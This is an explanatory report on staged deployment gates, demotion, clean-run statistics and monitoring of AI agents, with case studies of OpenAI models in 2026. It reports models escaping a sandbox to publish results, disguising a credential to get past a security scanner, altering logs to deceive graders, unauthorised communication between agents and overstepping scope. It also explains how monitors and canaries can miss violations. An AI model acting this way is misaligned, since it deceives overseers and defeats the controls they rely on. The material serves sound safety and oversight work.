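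In *shadow mode*, the agent works on real inputs, but the software around it blocks any action that would have an effect. Testers can therefore introduce real inputs before they allow real effects. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security in agents (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), places this step between sandbox tests and the first live use. Shadow mode works less well for long tasks. For example, once the software blocks an agent's first change to a payroll, the agent either sees that nothing happened or receives an imitation response, and from then on its run differs from a real one. Shadow mode therefore gives better evidence about the first important action than about the tenth. It also doesn't protect the privacy of the records that the agent reads.

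A stage can be divided into steps. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. For the payroll agent, that could mean spending a month on the code that prints payslips, where the company can correct a mistake by reprinting, before it works on the code that sends bank transfers.

### What a gate asks for

Qi and colleagues group their gates into three tiers:

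| Tier | What the developer runs | What the agent must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replays of past incidents and of known good runs | No return of any top-priority failure, and no broken rule in the policy tests |
| 1 | Simulations, sandbox tests and deliberate attacks | Rates of catastrophic events and of successful attacks below set limits, and no serious leak |
| 2 | Shadow mode or limited live use | Few anomalies, with an automatic return to the previous version after a violation |

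Tier 0 takes few enough resources that developers can repeat it after every change to a prompt or a tool to catch repaired faults that come back. In all three tiers, the developer sets limits on harm before trying to improve speed and success rates, so an agent can't make up for breaking the rules by performing well.

As a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, Qi and colleagues suggest that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. This may be too loose for a busy agent. If it handled 5,000 equally risky tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean five catastrophes daily. The limit should therefore depend on how much work the next stage involves. (Showing that a rate really is below the limit takes a lot of runs, which is a statistical question of its own.)

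The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents. In that report, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a principle of *validated deployment*, under which the conditions for releasing an agent should match its autonomy, the sensitivity of the work and the range of things it can do. A payroll agent, for example, could be approved to handle payslips but not bank transfers. The principle also covers updates and withdrawal, because the contributors don't regard any approval as permanent.

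They divide the work among three parties. The agent's developer builds the test environments, the organisation that deploys the agent decides how much autonomy to grant and when to change it, and outside evaluators check that the agent meets the conditions. This suits payroll, because only the customer knows how unusual its payroll is. But a small customer may not know how to set such conditions and will probably accept whatever the vendor suggests.

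### Moving an agent back

*Demotion* returns an agent to an earlier stage or removes some of its permissions. It is less drastic than an emergency stop, and developers can use it while they are still unsure what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a scheme from Amazon's cloud business in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and lose autonomy automatically when the system detects a security event. An automatic rule works quickly, and nobody has to argue about whether the promotion was a mistake. False alarms will sometimes trigger it, but they usually just cause a delay.

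Promotion should require much more evidence than demotion. Weeks of clean work might justify moving an agent forward one stage, but a single credible sign of trouble should be enough to move it back. The rule should also specify how far back it goes. If the payroll agent changes an employee's bank details without approval, it should probably return to the sealed machine, because its conduct is in doubt and supervised use would leave it close to live data. If it only writes poor code for one customer's unusual system, the developer can withdraw it from that customer and keep it running for the others.

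After an agent is demoted, somebody has to check what it can actually reach, because it can regain its old permissions without anyone noticing. Singh and colleagues want tests to verify that a system recovering from a stop doesn't silently regain unsafe authority. They have powered machines in mind, but a software agent can also regain authority this way when someone restarts it from a saved configuration that still contains the old permissions.

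Dependence on the agent is harder to deal with. After a year of general use, a customer may have nobody left who can update the payroll program by hand, and salaries are still due every month. The developer will then be very reluctant to withdraw the agent, even if the written rule requires it. Keeping withdrawal possible requires a working copy of the previous version and a person who knows how to use it.

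### Gates inside training

The stages so far apply to a finished model, but a model can do harm before it is finished. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. For an agent, those tasks often involve running code and using tools. A developer can put gates before a training run starts, at checkpoints during it, and before staff first use the resulting model.

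OpenAI used the first kind after the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It delayed its largest planned RL run for longer while it used smaller runs to examine the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

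A small run is good evidence about the training environment, since it may well reveal leaks in the sandbox or things the monitors miss. It is weaker evidence about the model that the large run will produce, because that model may have skills and behaviors that no smaller one had.

At a checkpoint, the developer can repeat a fixed set of tests and, if the model's conduct has got worse, go back to an earlier copy. Training the model on the failed tests until it passes can teach it the tests without improving its conduct elsewhere. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. Qi and colleagues still recommend hidden test sets that change from time to time. A sensible compromise is to train on some incidents and keep others back for the gate.

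On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Training doesn't quite fit this definition. There is no system to examine before the run, so the argument has to rest on the controls around it and on earlier models. A developer might argue that the training machines cannot reach live services, that monitoring covers every tool call, that staff can end the run, and that all this would hold even if the new model were much better at hacking than the last one.

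Engineers can check the route, the monitoring and the off-switch within days, but the claim about a much better hacker is a judgement about a model that doesn't exist yet. A safety case can't remove that uncertainty. It does put the judgement in writing so that a reviewer can challenge it, though this is useful only if the reviewer can stop the run.

### Three OpenAI models

OpenAI's models of 2026 went through something like this whole procedure, although the company improvised parts of it.

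The earliest case is an unnamed model that OpenAI trained to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored it. During a benchmark run, the model had instructions to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. On another occasion, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again.

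OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

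This is a good example of demotion and return, but the replay is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as OpenAI points out, a replayed model doesn't always repeat its misconduct. The severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck. In one "low-severity" miss, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out. Ratings at a gate should reflect what the agent attempted as well as what happened, because the next attempt may succeed.

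OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but this could not undo the disclosure. Other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure did no obvious harm, but a leaked password or a customer's data would have been just as impossible to take back.

OpenAI published this account the same day its staff linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been supervising one model carefully in internal use while other agents ran in an evaluation with far less supervision. It later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and frontier RL training, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run with tools. A developer can therefore design its stages well and still have its worst incident during an activity they don't cover.

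GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when a capability finding arrives in the middle of development:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for cyber capability. It pauses internal work with Astra that falls short of stricter security rules. |
| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still waiting to move to more secure machines. Safety research goes first. |
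| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large RL run, which is for future versions of Astra. |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached the Critical level. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra. |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the evidence had appeared over a few days and that the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that models of this class must now pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

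Astra entered two stages at once. Most users got a version that refuses advanced hacking work, and only a small group of testers could use it for such work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release because of concerns about hacking, while OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and both descriptions are reasonable. A stage therefore applies to a combination of model, permissions and users, not to a model alone.

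Supervision also differs between products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, it may ask the user to review the action. When a customer's own software calls the model, there may be nobody to ask, so the task stops.

OpenAI based one of its release tests on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the commercial product's safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra carried out the unrequested supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's simulation, which the institute described 25 days after the release. A release test based on the last incident may therefore miss a different kind of attack.

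The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October public release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope. The public knows much less about this decision than about the other two, including how often the model overstepped and what would have counted as a pass. In one respect it is still the clearest of the three cases, because a conduct test apparently changed a launch date without a public disaster prompting the change.

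### Driverless cars in California

California has for years required companies to get state approval for each stage of testing and deploying driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

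In April 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum distance for each stage of testing, 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The rules at the time required companies to report collisions within ten days and submit an annual list of every time a test car's automation disengaged. The proposal would extend reporting to events such as hard braking and cars that stop and block the road. Federal rules separately require prompt reports of certain crashes.

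The best-known demotion happened to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, which moved the company back two stages and left it only the permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV objected to the car's behaviour and also found that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Qi and colleagues also trace the failure partly to what the company disclosed after the crash. A regulator that relies on a developer's reports has good reason to demote a system when it can no longer trust those reports.

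A stage with a human supervisor is only as safe as the supervision. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver wasn't paying attention, and the car's emergency braking was disabled. An engineer who has to approve two hundred of the payroll agent's changes in a day may also stop paying attention.

The comparison with AI agents fails in several ways. Miles are a fairly uniform measure of experience, whereas an hour spent on payslips is little evidence of how an agent would handle bank transfers. A car can only hurt people near it, while an agent with a network connection can reach computers anywhere, and thousands of copies can do so within hours. Evaluation awareness also has no real counterpart in cars. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests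 because engineers deliberately programmed them to.

Most importantly, the DMV can refuse a permit, while no authority in the United States has a comparable power over the stages at OpenAI. This difference comes from law rather than technology, so legislators could remove it.

### Objections to staging

Some critics doubt that stages can work at all when capability jumps, because a developer may pass a system through four stages and then find something much stronger at the fifth. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. The company learned that Astra might be at the Critical level when it was already using Astra internally, and some of that use didn't meet the security rules it then thought necessary. The long-running model is an even more awkward example. Its sandbox had seemed adequate mainly because earlier models gave up, so an existing weakness became dangerous when a more persistent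 model arrived.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model fixed while they widen its access, sending every new version back to an earlier stage, and building containment for a system much more capable than the one they last measured. Gates inside training also help because developers can test for the jump there before anyone uses the model. These measures don't let a developer predict a jump, but they make it more likely that any jump happens while the agent has little access. That is a strong reason to have stages, even for someone who thinks capability is unpredictable.

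Competition is the more practical worry, because a rival may launch first while a company spends three months at a gate. OpenAI admits that its new security rules caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Astra went from a possible Critical rating to release in 27 days. Much of the work had begun earlier, so that may have been long enough, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the release date depended on the evidence or on a schedule.

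A developer can make its gates harder to shorten by publishing the conditions before the results are known, but this helps only while the company is willing to embarrass itself. A rule that binds all competitors is more durable, and companies have started to ask for one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Lehane has an interest in the proposal, since he is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and large companies can often afford rules that smaller rivals cannot. But a minimum that applies to everyone, like California's minimum mileage, would at least stop the most impatient company from setting the pace.

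The last objection, which Apollo Research also raises, is that internal use is already deployment, so a gate at the public launch comes too late. This is largely correct. The long-running model published its work publicly during a company evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI's customers were using better-guarded models than its own researchers.

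Internal use has advantages over a public launch. The developer knows every user, can read every log, and can withdraw the model in an afternoon without breaking a contract. These are reasons to make internal use an early stage, but it still needs a gate before it. OpenAI was slow to write this into its policy. In May 2026, its Frontier Governance Framework applied the company's risk process to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. By September, the company required a blocking evaluation before internal use of its strongest models. A developer planning its stages today should start from the September practice and count any run, including training runs and tests, as internal use if the model can touch a real system.

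## How many clean runs justify the next stage

A gate might let the payroll agent advance only if it breaks its limits in fewer than 1% of runs. Testers can't observe that rate directly because they see only a limited number of runs. Even if all of those runs are clean, testers still have to work out how high the true rate could be.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the agent fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

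(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The limit also depends on the confidence level required to pass the gate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests trained control programs in simulation, needs about 45 clean runs for a 5% limit because it requires only 90% confidence.

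Developers can rearrange the formula to plan a stage. If the next stage involves N uses and the developer can tolerate F failures, the test needs about 3N/F clean runs. The payroll agent would need 300 clean runs before a stage with 200 changes under an engineer's approval, if two bad changes were tolerable. A general release with a million changes and 20 tolerable failures would require 150,000.

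### When some runs fail

In UK AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) contained violations, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But that rate combines seven models, and for Mythos 5 alone the interval is about 11% to 35%. The five models with no violations had only 44 runs between them, so their combined violation rate could still be as high as 6.6%.

All these intervals treat the runs as independent, so they are probably too narrow. AISI traces the violations mainly to one agent's sustained line of activity.

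### Runs that share a scenario

If an agent doesn't use a planted password in the first run, it probably won't in the next nine runs of the same scenario either, so those nine runs add little evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale for such groups of related runs, from full independence to correlation so strong that each group counts as one observation.

With N scenarios and R runs of each, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

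NR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. For 30 scenarios run 10 times each, the table shows what 300 clean runs are worth.

| ρ | Effective runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A tester who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would report a limit of 1% when the evidence supports only about 5%. (Putting the effective number into the zero-failure formula is itself an approximation.)

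A clean record contains no information about ρ because every run ended the same way, so testers have to take a value from other data. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on coding problems, with a median of 0.744. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Both studies measured correct answers, and ρ may be different for misconduct, so a cautious tester should assume a high value.

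Whether the correlation matters also depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. The relevant claim for a gate is about new problems, since the agent won't face the same 30 scenarios in deployment.

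Writing more scenarios is therefore usually better than repeating the existing ones. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with 4 runs each gave a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. (Another formula in their paper divides by the total number of runs, which is the pooling mistake.) But good scenarios take time to write. If a new one costs 20 times as much as a run, the optimum under the formula from Zhou and colleagues, using the variances from their coding benchmark, is two or three runs per scenario. That is also enough to estimate ρ if the results vary.

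### Retrying until the system passes

A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing a test that requires 59 clean runs in a row. If its developer can take the test three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 14%. With ten attempts, it is 39%.

Developers often have a good reason to retry, since even a system that fails 1% of runs will fail the 59-run test 45% of the time. A rule can allow retries if it fixes the number of attempts in advance and requires more clean runs in each. With three attempts at 80 clean runs, a system that fails 5% of runs again has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing.

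If engineers repair the system between attempts, the count of clean runs should restart at zero. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, consider tests in which engineers must find and remove the fault behind any failure. The repaired system is then a new version, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test runs as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software.

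### Looking at the results along the way

Even a single test can give a system several chances to pass if the tester extends it after a failure. Suppose a tester plans 59 runs, which would support a 5% limit on the failure rate if all were clean, but sees one failure. One failure in 93 runs would support the same limit, so the tester continues to 93. After a second failure, the tester extends the test to 124 runs. Each rule is correct if the tester chooses it beforehand, but using them one after another passes a system with a 5% failure rate 9% of the time.

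Clinical trials have the same problem, because researchers want to stop early if a drug clearly works or does harm. *Group sequential* designs fix the number of looks before the trial starts and demand stronger evidence at each, so that the total risk of a false conclusion stays at the agreed level. A similar plan for the agent would look like this:

| | Improvised | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with no failures in | 59 runs | 73 runs |
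| Otherwise, pass with one failure in | 93 runs | 108 runs |
| Otherwise, pass with two failures in | 124 runs | 140 runs |
| Chance that a 5% system passes | 9.3% | 5.0% |

The planned version also rejects fewer good systems. A system that fails 1% of the time has an 86% chance of passing it, compared with 55% for the single 59-run test. The planned version suits minor violations, such as listing files outside the working folder, but a serious violation should end the test.

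Some testers want to check the results after every run. Ordinary confidence intervals may become invalid if testers keep checking them and stop when they like the result. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses *anytime-valid* inference, whose guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops.

A simple anytime-valid rule works like a bet. The tester starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each clean run and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and passes the system if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

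0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

The score then does not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A system with no failures passes after 73 runs, and each failure adds about 40 runs. The numbers 0.99 and 0.01 come from a guess that a good system fails 1% of the time. A bad guess makes the test longer but does not increase the chance of a false pass.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to auditors who choose each new case based on what they have already found. This suits safety testing, where people tend to follow up anything suspicious. But the simple betting rule doesn't solve the problem of shared scenarios, because after several clean runs of one scenario, the next run is less likely to fail than the 5% the calculation assumes.

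Another kind of stopping rule aims for a precise estimate instead of a pass or fail. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents UK AISI's software for this, which cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% in nine settings. The software runs more trials when the measured success rate is below 1%, to avoid missing rare successes at a dangerous task. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, though a separate analysis examined this safeguard. The reduction is therefore likely to be smaller for a gate with a 1% limit.

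### When failed attempts leave something behind

A clean record in a capability test is harder to interpret if the dangerous task has several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test in which testers divided a task into four milestones. The model made ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state before it, and failed all 40. They ask how many more attempts, each at a single milestone, the model could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

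The answer is 185 attempts if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, but 10 if the model keeps every milestone it has reached. An agent with a lasting memory, or one that finds notes from other agents, as on OpenAI's message board, is closer to the second case. A gate should therefore account for what an agent keeps after a failure.

Both numbers also depend on the prepared states being at least as favourable to the model as the states it would reach by itself, and the test doesn't check this.

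### Tasks that don't resemble the work

The 3/n limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real payroll jobs involve a year-end correction, which no test scenario includes, and the agent fails half of them. Its overall failure rate is at least 1%, but even a million clean runs of the existing scenarios would not reveal these failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that tests can miss failures even when they perfectly resemble real use, because users often make orders of magnitude more requests than testers do. The paper gives each test request a continuous score for how close the model came to the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest scores, which can produce a forecast even when no test failed. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use contains a rare kind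 of input that the test lacks.

### Why clean runs cannot rule out a rare catastrophe

Testers need about three million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one run in a million. At 12 hours per run, testing the payroll agent would take more than 4,000 years of machine time. A thousand machines could finish in a little over four years, but that version of the agent would be obsolete by then. The runs would also have to be independent and realistic.

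A long clean record also supports less optimism about the future than it seems to. If testers start by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are clean too is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If testers start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after 2,995 clean runs there is a 50% chance that the next 2,996 will all be clean, and about a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Testers may have good reasons to start from a more favourable assumption, but they need to base it on something other than these runs.

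Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit long ago. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

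Better sampling helps somewhat. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a deliberately unsafe model and reweights them to match the model under test. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. However, it estimates the chance of a harmful output for a given input, so somebody still has to think of the input. With agents, deliberately producing many severe failures can also be dangerous.

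### What else the gate needs

The most useful additional evidence concerns the controls around the agent. Suppose 299 clean runs show that the agent attempts a forbidden bank transfer less than 1% of the time, and a filter blocks all of 299 attempts that testers planted. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden transfer succeeds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 30,000 clean runs. (The chance that both limits hold is at least 90%, not 95%.)

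As with nested boundaries, the saving depends on independence, and an agent that can plan such a transfer may also be good at disguising it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier result that testing components separately has no advantage over testing the whole if component failures can depend on each other in any way.

A hard limit can cap the damage no matter how often an agent fails. If the bank refuses any payment above $5,000 and any daily total above $20,000, and the agent cannot change those settings, it can lose at most $20,000 a day. Testers can check the settings in an afternoon.

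Other evidence can justify the starting assumption. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright mention experience with similar systems, the quality of the development process and expert judgement. According to *Safety Case Templates*, relatively high confidence before testing could reduce the testing a driverless car needs to a feasible amount. This confidence is harder to justify for a new AI model, because a more capable model may do things its predecessor never tried.

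If a failure could do irreversible harm that no control would limit, and clean runs are the only evidence that the agent is safe, the gate should withhold the permission that makes the harm possible. Without permission to send bank transfers, the payroll agent can still prepare them for a person to send.

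## Monitoring a system under test

A run counts as clean when nobody detects a violation, so a clean record is weaker evidence when the monitoring misses violations. If testers catch half of all violations, 299 clean runs support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% they would support if testers caught every violation.

### What to record at each layer

In the US agencies' October document, Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. According to the National Law Review, developers should define each agent's intended boundary and scope of action, since otherwise nobody can tell what is unexpected. They should then monitor the model, harness, host and network with both programmed rules and real-time monitors.

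Suppose the payroll agent finds its colleague's password and uses it to fetch the missing package. Each layer would capture a different part of this:

| Layer | What to record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, written reasoning, messages, model version | The agent's argument that it may use the password | Anything the agent does without writing about it |
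| Harness | Every tool call and its result, including refused calls | The commands that opened the log and used the password | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| Host | Running programs, files opened or changed, logins | A script that is still using the password an hour later | The reason for any of this |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | A download from a server that is not on the allowlist | Anything that stays inside the machine |

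A forbidden download in the network record could come from the agent or from a fault in the harness. If testers also read the agent's reasoning, they can often tell whether it misread its instructions or knew it was crossing a limit. To combine the records, they need the same clock at every layer and a label that ties each entry to a run. Without labels, they cannot tell which of several hundred agents sent a given request to a shared package server.

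At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may not capture unauthorised actions by agents. ExecutiveGov reports that they made recording the reasoning layer a technical priority. But a conventional security tool raised the alert that led OpenAI to its agents on 19 July, after detecting unusual identity-related calls. The company's reasoning monitors were not running on those evaluations. This is a good reason to record accounts and permissions too, although the agencies don't list them as a separate layer. OpenAI has since started to build a common baseline for its research systems that includes accounts and permissions, and is adding sensors on host machines.

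### Canaries and protected records

A *canary* is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. Testers of the payroll agent could put a login for a fictitious second payroll server outside the virtual machine. If somebody uses that login, the agent has probably left its bounds. They could also invent an employee with a very unusual name, add her to the records the agent may read, and have the gateway raise an alarm if her name appears in outgoing traffic. The agencies recommend canaries for catching escaped agents, and OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires".

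Canaries produce few false alarms, though a backup program that opens every file may set one off. A canary belongs where an agent that keeps to its task would never come across it, whereas the bait in a propensity test such as Siren has to be tempting and easy to find. An untouched canary is weak evidence of containment, because the agent may have escaped without encountering it.

The agencies also want developers to prevent agents from reaching or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. Software outside the sandbox should write each record as the event happens and send it to a store that accepts new entries but no changes. Testers can compare the agent's own summary of its work with these records, but they shouldn't treat the summary as the record.

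In the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to deceive the automatic grader. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out successful attempts that nobody observed.

Complete records contain every password and salary that the agent read, so testers have to guard the log store at least as carefully as the systems being logged.

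### Live review and later review

A check that happens before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. OpenAI's Auto-review works this way for tool calls that need elevated permissions. A monitor can also work *asynchronously*, examining what the agent has already done while the agent carries on. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes such a system. The system can stop a conversation when it identifies a possible problem, but by then the action may be complete. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

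After a run ends, reviewers can take the time to read all of it and search for patterns that nobody knew about when it happened. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A live monitor that only counted incidents would not have shown this rise, so monitors should record severity as well.

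Live review is worth the effort mainly for actions that testers can't undo. If a payroll agent writes bad code in a sealed machine, testers can find it the next day and lose nothing. But if the agent sends salaries to a stranger, a later review can't reverse the payment.

### Silent monitoring and diverse supervisors

In *silent monitoring*, the agent never receives the monitor's findings. Lu proposes a monitor that collects actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It doesn't question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write its findings anywhere the agent could read them. This is meant to avoid increasing the agent's evaluation awareness, and there is some evidence that this matters. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted by Gizmodo, describes an evaluation in which merely telling the model about a monitor of its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning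 disproportionately.

If the agent isn't told what monitoring finds, the findings can't correct it, and it may build on a small mistake for hours. Fuller records and a lower threshold for alerts take more computing, storage and staff time. The agent may still suspect that it is being monitored, so Lu wants the controls to work even if it changes its behaviour in response.

Lu illustrates diverse supervisors with an agent that tries to upload a message to a shared package service. The agent's permissions may allow the upload, so a supervisor that checks only permissions would approve it. Another supervisor, which checks for effects on other agents, might detect that the message opens a channel between runs that should be separate. Each supervisor receives the requested action, the task, the permissions and the history of the run. The controls then allow the action, block it, or hold it for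 a person to review. That person needs to see the supervisors' verdicts, the evidence and any disagreement.

If the supervisors need five seconds per action, they add almost three hours to a run of 2,000 actions. Testers should therefore decide in advance which actions need which assessments. They should also decide in advance when a run should be stopped without asking anyone, since Lu doesn't want supervisors to deliberate while an agent may be affecting real people.

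Supervisors can't be silent, because the agent can learn something when they block an action. In a well-sealed sandbox, it seems best to monitor most actions silently and use supervisors only for the few that could do damage beyond the inner sandbox.

### How many alerts people have to read

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the clean runs. That gives 90 real alerts and 999 false ones, or 1,089 in all. Only about one alert in twelve is real, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of runs correctly. Reading every alert at 15 minutes each would take one person nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

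Testers can usually make a monitor more or less sensitive. The first and last rows below use invented but plausible rates for the same 100,000 runs:

| Setting | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 2 |

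These rates apply to whole runs. If a monitor judges each action separately, a run with 1,000 actions gives it 1,000 chances to be wrong. To flag only 1% of clean runs, it could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 100,000.

Evaluators can accept more false alarms in a test than in ordinary use, partly because violations are much more common in tests. In UK AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs contained violations. Across all 122 runs, the most sensitive setting in the table would have produced about ten real alerts and six false ones, which one person could read in an afternoon. In ordinary use, with ten million runs and the same share of violations as in the table, that setting would produce about half a million alerts.

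The consequences of an error also differ. A false alarm in a test wastes a tester's time and perhaps a run, while in ordinary use it may interrupt a customer who has done nothing wrong. A missed violation in a test is more serious than it looks, because the system may then pass a gate it should have failed.

### Testing the monitors

Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs would probably not reveal what the monitor missed. At the middle setting, the ten missed violations are spread among nearly 99,000 unflagged runs, and a sample of 300 would most likely contain none. Testers therefore have to plant violations to measure the catch rate. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted cases, its true catch rate for such cases is probably between 83% and 94%.

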